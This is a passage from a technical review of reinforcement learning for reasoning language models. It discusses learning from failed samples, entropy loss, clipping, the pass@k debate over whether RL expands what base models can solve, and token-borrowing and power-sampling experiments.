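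*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, compares the model's RL method with ReST. In this comparison, ReST fit the best responses from the current model at each iteration, so both methods used fresh samples and the main difference was that the RL method also learned from failures. The RL method needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that failures speed up learning on long chains of reasoning, though the report shows the result only as training curves and the methods may differ in other ways. The near tie between RAFT++ and GRPO suggests that learning from failures improves accuracy less on shorter maths solutions.

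Later work extends the pattern beyond maths problems with an answer key. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. Training only on successes quickly cut entropy and shortened the answers, while training only on failures kept entropy higher and lengthened them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers verifiers that are reliable only when they reject a response. On both starting models, its failures-only method had the best average pass@16 of the RL methods tested. Zhu and colleagues' Weighted REINFORCE, which gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures, came second.

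### When penalising failures does harm

Penalizing a failed sample helps only if the probability this frees can move to good responses. If a correct response has a probability of one in a million, nearly all the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. This may be why training only on failures scored zero on Countdown for Samineni and colleagues, whose starting models almost never solved those puzzles. The 2026 negative-only method guards against this by scaling each prompt's penalty by the share of the responses to that prompt that the verifier did not reject.

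Zhu and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably after hundreds of steps of training only on failures. Weighted REINFORCE, which also gives successes a small weight, did not have this problem, so even that small weight seems to stabilise training.

Correct and wrong solutions also share a lot of text, such as sound opening steps, and GRPO penalises this text along with the error when a solution is wrong. The penalty has less effect on tokens the model is confident in, because the push on a token's score shrinks as its probability approaches 1. In the simple case above, a token with a probability of 99% gets a push of only 0.01. *ResRL* (2026) analyses how gradients from wrong responses interfere with those from correct ones, and weakens the penalty where the model represents the two kinds of response similarly.

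*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a result by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from nearly correct answers than from random wrong ones. The paper's method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. One advantage of sampling failures from the policy being trained is that they tend to be plausible, at least in the sense of being likely under that policy.

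### Why samples go stale

If a fixed pool contains no correct response to a problem, the model can't learn from that problem through RFT, however long it trains. But if training on easier problems raises its success rate on that problem from 1% to 20%, a group of eight fresh samples has an 83% chance of including a correct response it can train on.

Failed samples also become outdated as the model trains. In the four-response example, C is at first five times as common as D. If training reduces C to 2% and leaves D at 10%, D becomes the main error. A fixed pool still contains five times as many samples of C as of D, so most penalties fall on a mistake the model has nearly stopped making. Repeating those penalties can keep changing the model long after they stop being useful.

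The benefit of fresh samples is easier to explain than to measure. Chaudhry's three-round run can't isolate it, because the later rounds also added samples and optimiser steps. The Kimi comparison can't either, because both methods resampled.

Old successful samples can still be worth keeping. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual prompts during GRPO and found that models lost the ability to solve some of them. Mixing past successful responses back into training reduced unrecovered losses and better preserved pass@k at up to 128 attempts. The paper tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 2's developers did something similar when they brought back old samples to restore the model's ability to rhyme.

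### Why on-policy training forgets less

Fresh samples also affect abilities outside the training task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with little loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. SFT on outside demonstrations produced similar gains but much more forgetting.

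To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Samples from outside sources | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO raises the probability of correct responses relative to wrong ones. Simply lowering the probability of the outside failures had made training unstable. The two methods in the top row forgot little, less than the two in the bottom row. Lai and colleagues had attributed RL's resistance to forgetting to its use of failures, but here filtering on fresh samples, which uses no failures, did about as well as GRPO.

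The experiment compares a model's own samples with samples from another source, so it doesn't compare fresh samples with old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's output distribution on the new task, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights changed. For the language models, it explained 71%.

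In that experiment, a network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so it could label a 4 as 2 or 8. The researchers calculated the always-correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The labels match the ideal target of filtering, so a single round of RFT should also cause little forgetting if it has enough samples. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL, which suggests that constant resampling is not the only way to stay close to the starting model.

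*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small follow-up study, found that how far training moved a model's output distribution did not alone predict how much the model forgot. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that trains the student model on its own outputs under a teacher's guidance. Both moved the distribution by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092 on a measure other than KL), but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after ordinary fine-tuning and 95% after the other method.

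*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while replaying their own responses to earlier ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.93 points to 0.65 when the replayed data equalled 10% of the budget. The paper attributes this more to the responses coming from the model's own distribution than to their quality. But replaying the model's low-scoring responses did worse than replaying the original training data, so quality evidently matters too.

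Correct outside demonstrations can also use a style that differs from the model's. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple one-token classifier, that learning such a style can disrupt earlier predictions even when every demonstration is right. RL avoids this in that setting because it rewards all correct styles equally.

### How training uses up entropy

Fresh samples do not protect variety within the task itself. RAFT++ resampled at every iteration and still lost entropy faster than GRPO. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same decline across 11 models and three RL algorithms, with no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. They fit the relationship between the test score $R$ and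 the entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. When entropy reaches zero, the predicted score is $b - a$, and further training cannot raise it. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats, the formula predicts that a 73% fall yields 76% of the possible gain.

The four-response example shows that entropy falls when training makes a common response more likely or a rare one less likely, and rises when training does the opposite. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) divides token updates into four groups along similar lines and finds that two lower entropy and two raise it. As a model improves, more of its common responses are correct, so rewarding correctness mostly makes common responses more common. This applies to both filtering and policy gradients. Training only on failures slows the loss of entropy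 because it mainly penalises common mistakes, but it can lower entropy when the mistakes are rare.

Higher entropy is not always useful. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy cannot distinguish many correct strategies from many wrong answers. In the example, lowering C raises total entropy from 1.17 to 1.23, but the entropy among the correct responses falls from 0.56 to 0.52 because A gains more than B. In experiments in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), several methods greatly increased entropy without a corresponding improvement in reasoning.

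### Asymmetric clipping

Clipping also affects entropy, and its upper and lower limits have opposite effects. The upper limit mostly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops the optimiser from reducing a token's probability too far, which preserves alternatives and raises entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by training with random rewards, which should leave entropy unchanged on average without clipping. With both limits at 20%, entropy fell, so the upper limit, which lowers entropy, had a stronger effect than the lower limit, which raises it. Their proof relies on the fact that language models usually have one dominant next token. In one Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78%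 of positions before RL and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

The usual remedy, which also helped RAFT++, is to loosen only the upper limit. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) introduced this as "Clip-Higher". According to Swift's *DAPO* documentation, the upper limit rises from 20% to 28% while the lower one stays the same. A token that starts at 1% probability and rises by the maximum in every batch then needs 16 batches to reach 50%, instead of 22.

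Park and colleagues tested more extreme settings on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three runs of each. Removing the upper clipping limit raised average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks from 53.5 to 58.5 and left average single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.2 compared with 38.0. Removing the lower limit cut pass@32 to 50.2. The clipping rule therefore causes some of the lost coverage, which developers can recover without lowering single-attempt accuracy. Cui and colleagues instead restrain updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* page for this method reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

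### Whether "filtering" is still the right word

A method that resamples 300 times but trains only on successes is still filtering, since every training example is a response that passed the test. But after the first step, the responses come from an updated model instead of the starting model. By step 300, the method may be selecting from responses that the starting model would almost never have produced, as in the six-move puzzle. "Filtering" correctly describes how the method chooses its data, but we can infer little from that term about how far the final model can get from the original.

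"Filtering" is a worse description of GRPO, because GRPO also learns from the responses a filter would throw away. The clearest counterexample is failures-only training, which kept no good samples but still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on MATH from 63.2 to 75.7, almost as high as GRPO did. "Reward-weighted training on the model's own current samples" describes both methods more accurately. This doesn't show that either method teaches new skills. Zhu and colleagues interpret the failures-only result as a shift in probability from the model's usual mistakes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model.

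## Whether the starting model could already solve the same problems

Zhu and colleagues' interpretation of failures-only training is a version of the reweighting claim. Researchers can test this claim by giving the starting model many more attempts at each problem. If it can solve everything the RL-trained model solves, training has changed how often the model answers correctly, but not which problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test, and their paper was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS 2025.

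### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues mostly compared published RL models with the models they started from. For maths, they used Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models that score well on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one that solves maths problems from images. RL for these three had started from fine-tuned models.

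All models sampled at a moderately low temperature of 0.6. Responses could run to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for one of the programming models and its starting model. The models generated 128 responses per problem for most maths problems and 1,024 for those from AIME 2024 and AMC23. The base models received the same prompts as the RL models, without worked examples. They often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text, but with enough samples they still produced correct answers to hard problems.

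The RL models did better with a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models caught up, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 questions, at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the specialised RL models started nearly 30 points ahead but lost that lead as k grew.

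The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL model solved 20. The RL model solved one problem that the starting model had missed and missed four that it had solved.

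The Minerva benchmark may exaggerate the loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-32B had trained only on maths problems with integer answers. The SimpleRLZoo models had also trained only on maths, so part of the 9-point gap could reflect forgetting outside the training domain.

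### Lucky guesses

A maths verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model can pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on a given problem would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

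Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare successes, meaning correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the RL model's. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model's reasoning was sound in five of the six rare successes they could judge, and the RL model's in four of six. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the base model's rare successes were less sound than the RL model's.

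Wen and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a larger, automated check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at up to 1,024 attempts, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each solution several times.

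The base model again caught up with the RL model on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts, and the RL model showed no improvement on Minerva.

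Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the weak point of this method. Suppose the base model writes one sound solution in 1,024 attempts and the RL model writes 300. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound solution from each, the base model is marked as failing the problem, while the RL model still passes. False acceptances can instead raise the score of a model that writes many flawed but correct-looking solutions, since the judge only has to accept one of them. Wen and colleagues checked some hard cases by hand and reported lenient, majority and strict versions of the judge's verdict. These steps limit both kinds of error but don't remove them.

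They also prove that a reward for correct answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantage of a sound response is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

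which is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. Filtering has the same property. If 20% of responses are sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then 69% of the responses that pass the filter are sound. The theorem explains how training makes sound reasoning more common, but it assumes that the model already produces some.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) offers another explanation for gains in CoT-Pass@K. Its experiments used a model that can answer with or without an explicit thinking mode. After 100 steps of RL on maths with thinking switched off, CoT-Pass@K rose substantially at large K. But the starting model nearly matched the RL model's large-K results once thinking was switched on, so RL had mostly recovered an ability that the prompt format had suppressed. The experiment doesn't establish whether the same explanation holds for Qwen2.5-32B, which has no such mode, but it shows that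 a pass@k comparison can depend heavily on how researchers prompt the starting model.

### How likely the base model finds the RL model's solutions

Solving the same problems doesn't require using the same solutions. To compare the solutions themselves, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

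$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems and drew 16 responses to each from the base model and from its RL version. The RL responses had perplexities under the base model similar to those of the base model's own most predictable responses. They conclude that the RL model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

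Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution is ordinary except for one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, for example from 1.20 to 1.22, yet the base model would almost never write the solution. The perplexity test therefore supports the view that RL solutions are written in a style familiar to the base model, but it can't rule out that they depend on a key idea the base model would rarely produce.

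### Six algorithms and a stronger teacher

To check whether the choice of algorithm matters, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 2,000 competition-level problems with each of six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO, Reinforce++ and ReMax). On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 stayed between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. With every algorithm, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt was still more than 40 points below the share the base model solved in 256 attempts.

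These runs show little loss of coverage, and three of the algorithms slightly exceeded the base model on the held-out problems at 256 attempts. The loss became clear only when GRPO training continued:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
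| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. The model was increasingly fitting its 2,000 training problems, which may explain some of the lost coverage.

Lower entropy explains another part of the shortfall. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still below the base model's at large k. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of eight also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, whereas a strong penalty preserved coverage in the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues.

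A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly beat the base model at every k tested, while the RL version did not. DeepSeek made the distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by fine-tuning the base model on long solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. The result shows that pass@k can detect an expansion of coverage when one occurs. It is not a fair comparison of the training methods, though, because the distilled model learned from solutions it did not have to find itself.

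### Longer training on broader data

Another objection is that these RL runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) tested this by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer and on several kinds of task. It used GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training kept improving pass@k, and suggested that earlier runs had stopped before real exploration began.

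In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, re-examined the ProRL models question by question. They gave the starting model and each ProRL model up to 8,192 attempts per question and counted the questions that only one of the two solved. Across 3,404 questions in maths, science, programming, logic and general knowledge, the first ProRL model solved 36 that the starting model did not, but failed on 163 that the starting model solved. The second gained 48 and lost 175. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%.

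Even if training changed nothing, the trained model would solve some questions that the starting model missed, and miss some that it solved. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. There is then a 23% chance that only the starting model solves it and a 23% chance that only the trained model does. Chance alone would therefore produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

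The tally leaves out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained and where its designers reported some of the hardest cases for the starting model. Wu and colleagues analysed those puzzles separately, with up to 16,384 attempts, and found three patterns:

- On hard graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. Eight other tasks also ended level.
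- On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024. Two other tasks showed a similar reversal.
- On three tasks, including a larger version of graph colouring and BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, but prolonged training did not widen coverage overall. The starting model often wrote correct answers in a format that the verifier rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters, while ProRL had learned the expected format. Wu and colleagues corrected for this before counting. Without the correction, the comparison would have counted learning the format as new reasoning.

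Wu and colleagues also tracked a separate DAPO run on the same starting model. On AIME 2025, pass@256 started at 70.0, reached 73.3 at several points in training, and ended at 66.7. On OlympiadBench, it fell from 88.0 to 79.7 over 300 steps. The result can depend on when training stops, and in this run more training made coverage worse.

### Search agents

Most of these experiments concern models that write an answer without outside help. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, covers agents that search a document collection repeatedly before answering. Databricks started from the open model GLM 4.5 Air and trained one version, KARL-TREC, to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Graders scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained. Because a report could earn partial credit, *KARL* uses max@k, the best score among k attempts, instead of pass@k.

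Three rounds of RL raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0. With one attempt, the trained model matched the starting model's best of eight, and with two it exceeded the starting model's best of 16. The researchers interpret this as evidence that RL did more than concentrate probability on solutions the starting model could already produce.

Sixteen attempts are too few to support that conclusion. A response that the starting model produces 1% of the time is missing from 85% of sets of 16, but from only about 0.003% of sets of 1,024. A lead at k = 16 is also common in runs where the base model later overtakes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on maths and programming solved 62% of AIME 2024 in four attempts, while its base model solved 51% in 16. At 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 90% and the trained model 87%. KARL-TREC's advantage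 is larger than this, and a model can hardly produce a good report by guessing, so its coverage may well have grown. But the test set has only 65 questions, and 16 attempts don't show how the curves would continue.

A second KARL agent, trained to identify people or things from several clues, provides similar evidence. Before training, the researchers removed the questions that GLM 4.5 Air had failed in all 16 attempts. After RL, the agent could solve 37.2% of these questions at least some of the time. This figure can overstate generalisation, because another 16 attempts by the untrained model would also have solved some of them. For example, if the model's true success rate on a question is 5%, it has a 44% chance of failing all of the first 16 attempts and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Comparing the trained model with a second set of samples from the starting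 model would separate this effect from learning.

### Replications in 2026

Cheng and colleagues provide the most informative recent replication. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the already fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT with 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 maths problems, then drew 1,024 responses to each test problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved before and after RL.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
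|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

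The AIME changes amount to one or two problems out of 30, so each is weak evidence on its own. The BoxNet gains are much larger. They appeared in both models, although neither had trained on BoxNet, and they are consistent with what Wu and colleagues found for ProRL. Oddly, Gemma's pass@1 fell while its coverage nearly doubled. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data raised BoxNet coverage further, to 67.0, but lowered coverage on CodeContests, a programming test, to 60.5. Coverage can therefore rise or fall depending on the model, the test and the training data, and it grew most where the starting model rarely succeeded.

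Guessing can distort such results on multiple-choice tests like GPQA-Diamond. Qwen's base model solved 36.7% of the questions on one attempt and 100% within 1,024 attempts, while the RL model solved 97.5% within 1,024. But with four options per question, random guessing would find the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. The base model probably led only because its guesses were more varied.

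*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a much smaller replication. After 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop from 20 to 19 solved problems out of 30. None of the ten problems that the starting model failed became solvable, and Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result. Ten problems is a small sample, though. If RL had a 25% chance of making each one solvable, it would still gain none of them about 6% of the time. Verma presents the finding as decisive for that setup and notes that the experiment did not test ProRL's recipe.

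The stage at which RL begins may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, but only sharpened the model's existing distribution when supervised fine-tuning came first. The test used easy problems and few attempts, but it gives a reason why results from base and fine-tuned models might differ.

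### What pass@k cannot show

A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so success within an unlimited number of attempts is not evidence of ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, though with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token proof would take about $10^{500}$ attempts. A claim about what a model can do therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. Qu accordingly treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a model can reach, not as a definition of it.

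The same change can count as a new skill or as reweighting, depending on how many attempts the models get. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. At 1,024 attempts, the chance of solving it rises from 10% to almost 100%, which looks like a large gain in coverage. At 100,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve it. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that RL can widen or narrow coverage at a fixed number of attempts, k, merely by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. Their result depends on problems whose success rate is close to one in k, because a modest change in that rate can move them in or out of reach.

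Zero successes also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 8,192 failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 1 in 2,700. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) contains only problems that a base model never solved in a realistic number of attempts, so any success after training counts as an expansion of what the model can solve in that many attempts. This leaves RL more room to show gains than tests where base models already solve almost every problem. But a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts, so the benchmark also needs fresh samples from the base model as a control.

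Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, so it doesn't detect a change of method when both methods work. Cheng and colleagues had another language model sort 16 responses per question from Qwen's base and RL versions by their main strategy. The RL model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. Here too, 16 samples are few, so the base model may occasionally use binary search as well.

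Pass@k at large k also doesn't measure how useful a model is. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 responses to produce a correct one, and a reliable verifier to identify it. At the response length limit Yue and colleagues used for maths, that could take 16 million tokens. Without a verifier, choosing the most common answer wouldn't help unless the wrong answers were almost all different.

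As with the six-move puzzle, how reliably a model solves short problems can also determine whether it can solve longer ones. Both the ProRL model and the starting model solve each of the hard graph-colouring puzzles within 2,048 attempts. But if a larger task required solving ten of them in a row, with independent chances of success and no way to check each step, the ProRL model would complete it in 66% of attempts and the starting model in about one in 1.6 billion.

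## Which parts of the output change after training

Researchers can alter one aspect of the base model's output, without training the model, and measure how much of the RL model's advantage appears. This helps show which parts of a response RL has changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several such alterations under the same conditions.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths problems, with no SFT stage, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. For every method, they sampled 16 responses per problem, each with at most 8,192 tokens. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

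| Change to the base model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | – |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | 24.2 | none |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 | none |
| Open with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35% |
| Open with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 | 17% |
| Borrow the RL model's token where the models disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5% |
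| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100% |

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In the borrowing test, the base model and the RL model process the same text at every step. If their most probable next tokens match, the test samples the next token from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the RL model's most probable token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the RL model's token there recovered 90.5% of RL's gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, borrowing recovered 107% of the gain for the same pair of models, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

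Changing a small share of the tokens can change a response substantially. The responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens in each. The base model continues from the text that includes these tokens, so one early word can redirect everything after it. With borrowing, responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, which averaged 3,248 tokens, and close to the RL model's average of 6,504.

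The share of tokens that change is also a poor measure of the share of decisions that change. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word or a closing bracket, are almost fully determined by the preceding text, so any two competent models will agree on them. Park and colleagues found that most positions have one dominant next token even before RL.

### The opening word and the later choices

All 1,920 responses with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. The base model opens in many ways, often by calculating immediately. Forcing it to begin with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

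The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, more than half of RL's total gain. Where the models disagree, borrowing both stops random sampling and uses the RL model's token. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and inserted the base model's top token at each disagreement. Pass@1 was 14.7%, only 1.5 points above the opening alone, so most of the later gain depends on using the RL model's tokens.

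Another analysis covered 19 problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but solved at least once with borrowing. In the successful responses, 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary content words. Opening and pause words such as "Wait" made up only 2%, but some of them had visible effects. In one response, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and a borrowed "Wait" led into a check for double counting.

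Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse. Adding it whenever a section header followed a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Adding it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL model uses the word 5.7 times per response on average. Imitating the RL model's vocabulary is therefore not enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may improve the model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they tested only fixed rules, so this remains a guess.

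Borrowing also avoided the RL model's loss of coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, borrowing solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Drawing 92% of whole responses from the RL model and the rest from the base model gave the same pass@1 as borrowing but a pass@256 of only 61.5%. A decoder that runs both models at every token can therefore keep the better choices that RL teaches without the narrowing that comes with them.

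### How power sampling works

Several researchers have proposed that RL merely sharpens the model, making responses that were already likely even likelier. If so, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly, with no training and no verifier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by drawing responses from the power distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')^\alpha}.$$

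They use $\alpha = 4$, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Tomihari and Sato identify this distribution as the optimum of KL-penalised RL when the reward is the model's own log-probability, and $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to a penalty of $b = 1/3$.

Sampling at a low temperature also favours likely tokens, but it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first leads to one response with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives the first start more weight, because $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is larger than $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. Low-temperature sampling gives the first start a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it favours the second, although each response it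 leads to is less likely.

Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, because it runs over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities. The algorithm picks a random position in a draft and rewrites everything after it. It then divides the new version's probability under the power distribution by the old one's, and corrects for how likely each was to be proposed. If the resulting ratio is at least 1, it accepts the rewrite. Otherwise, it accepts the rewrite with a probability equal to the ratio. The method builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, attempts ten rewrites per block, and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

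### Success on MATH-500 and failure on AIME

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained by GRPO on MATH. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
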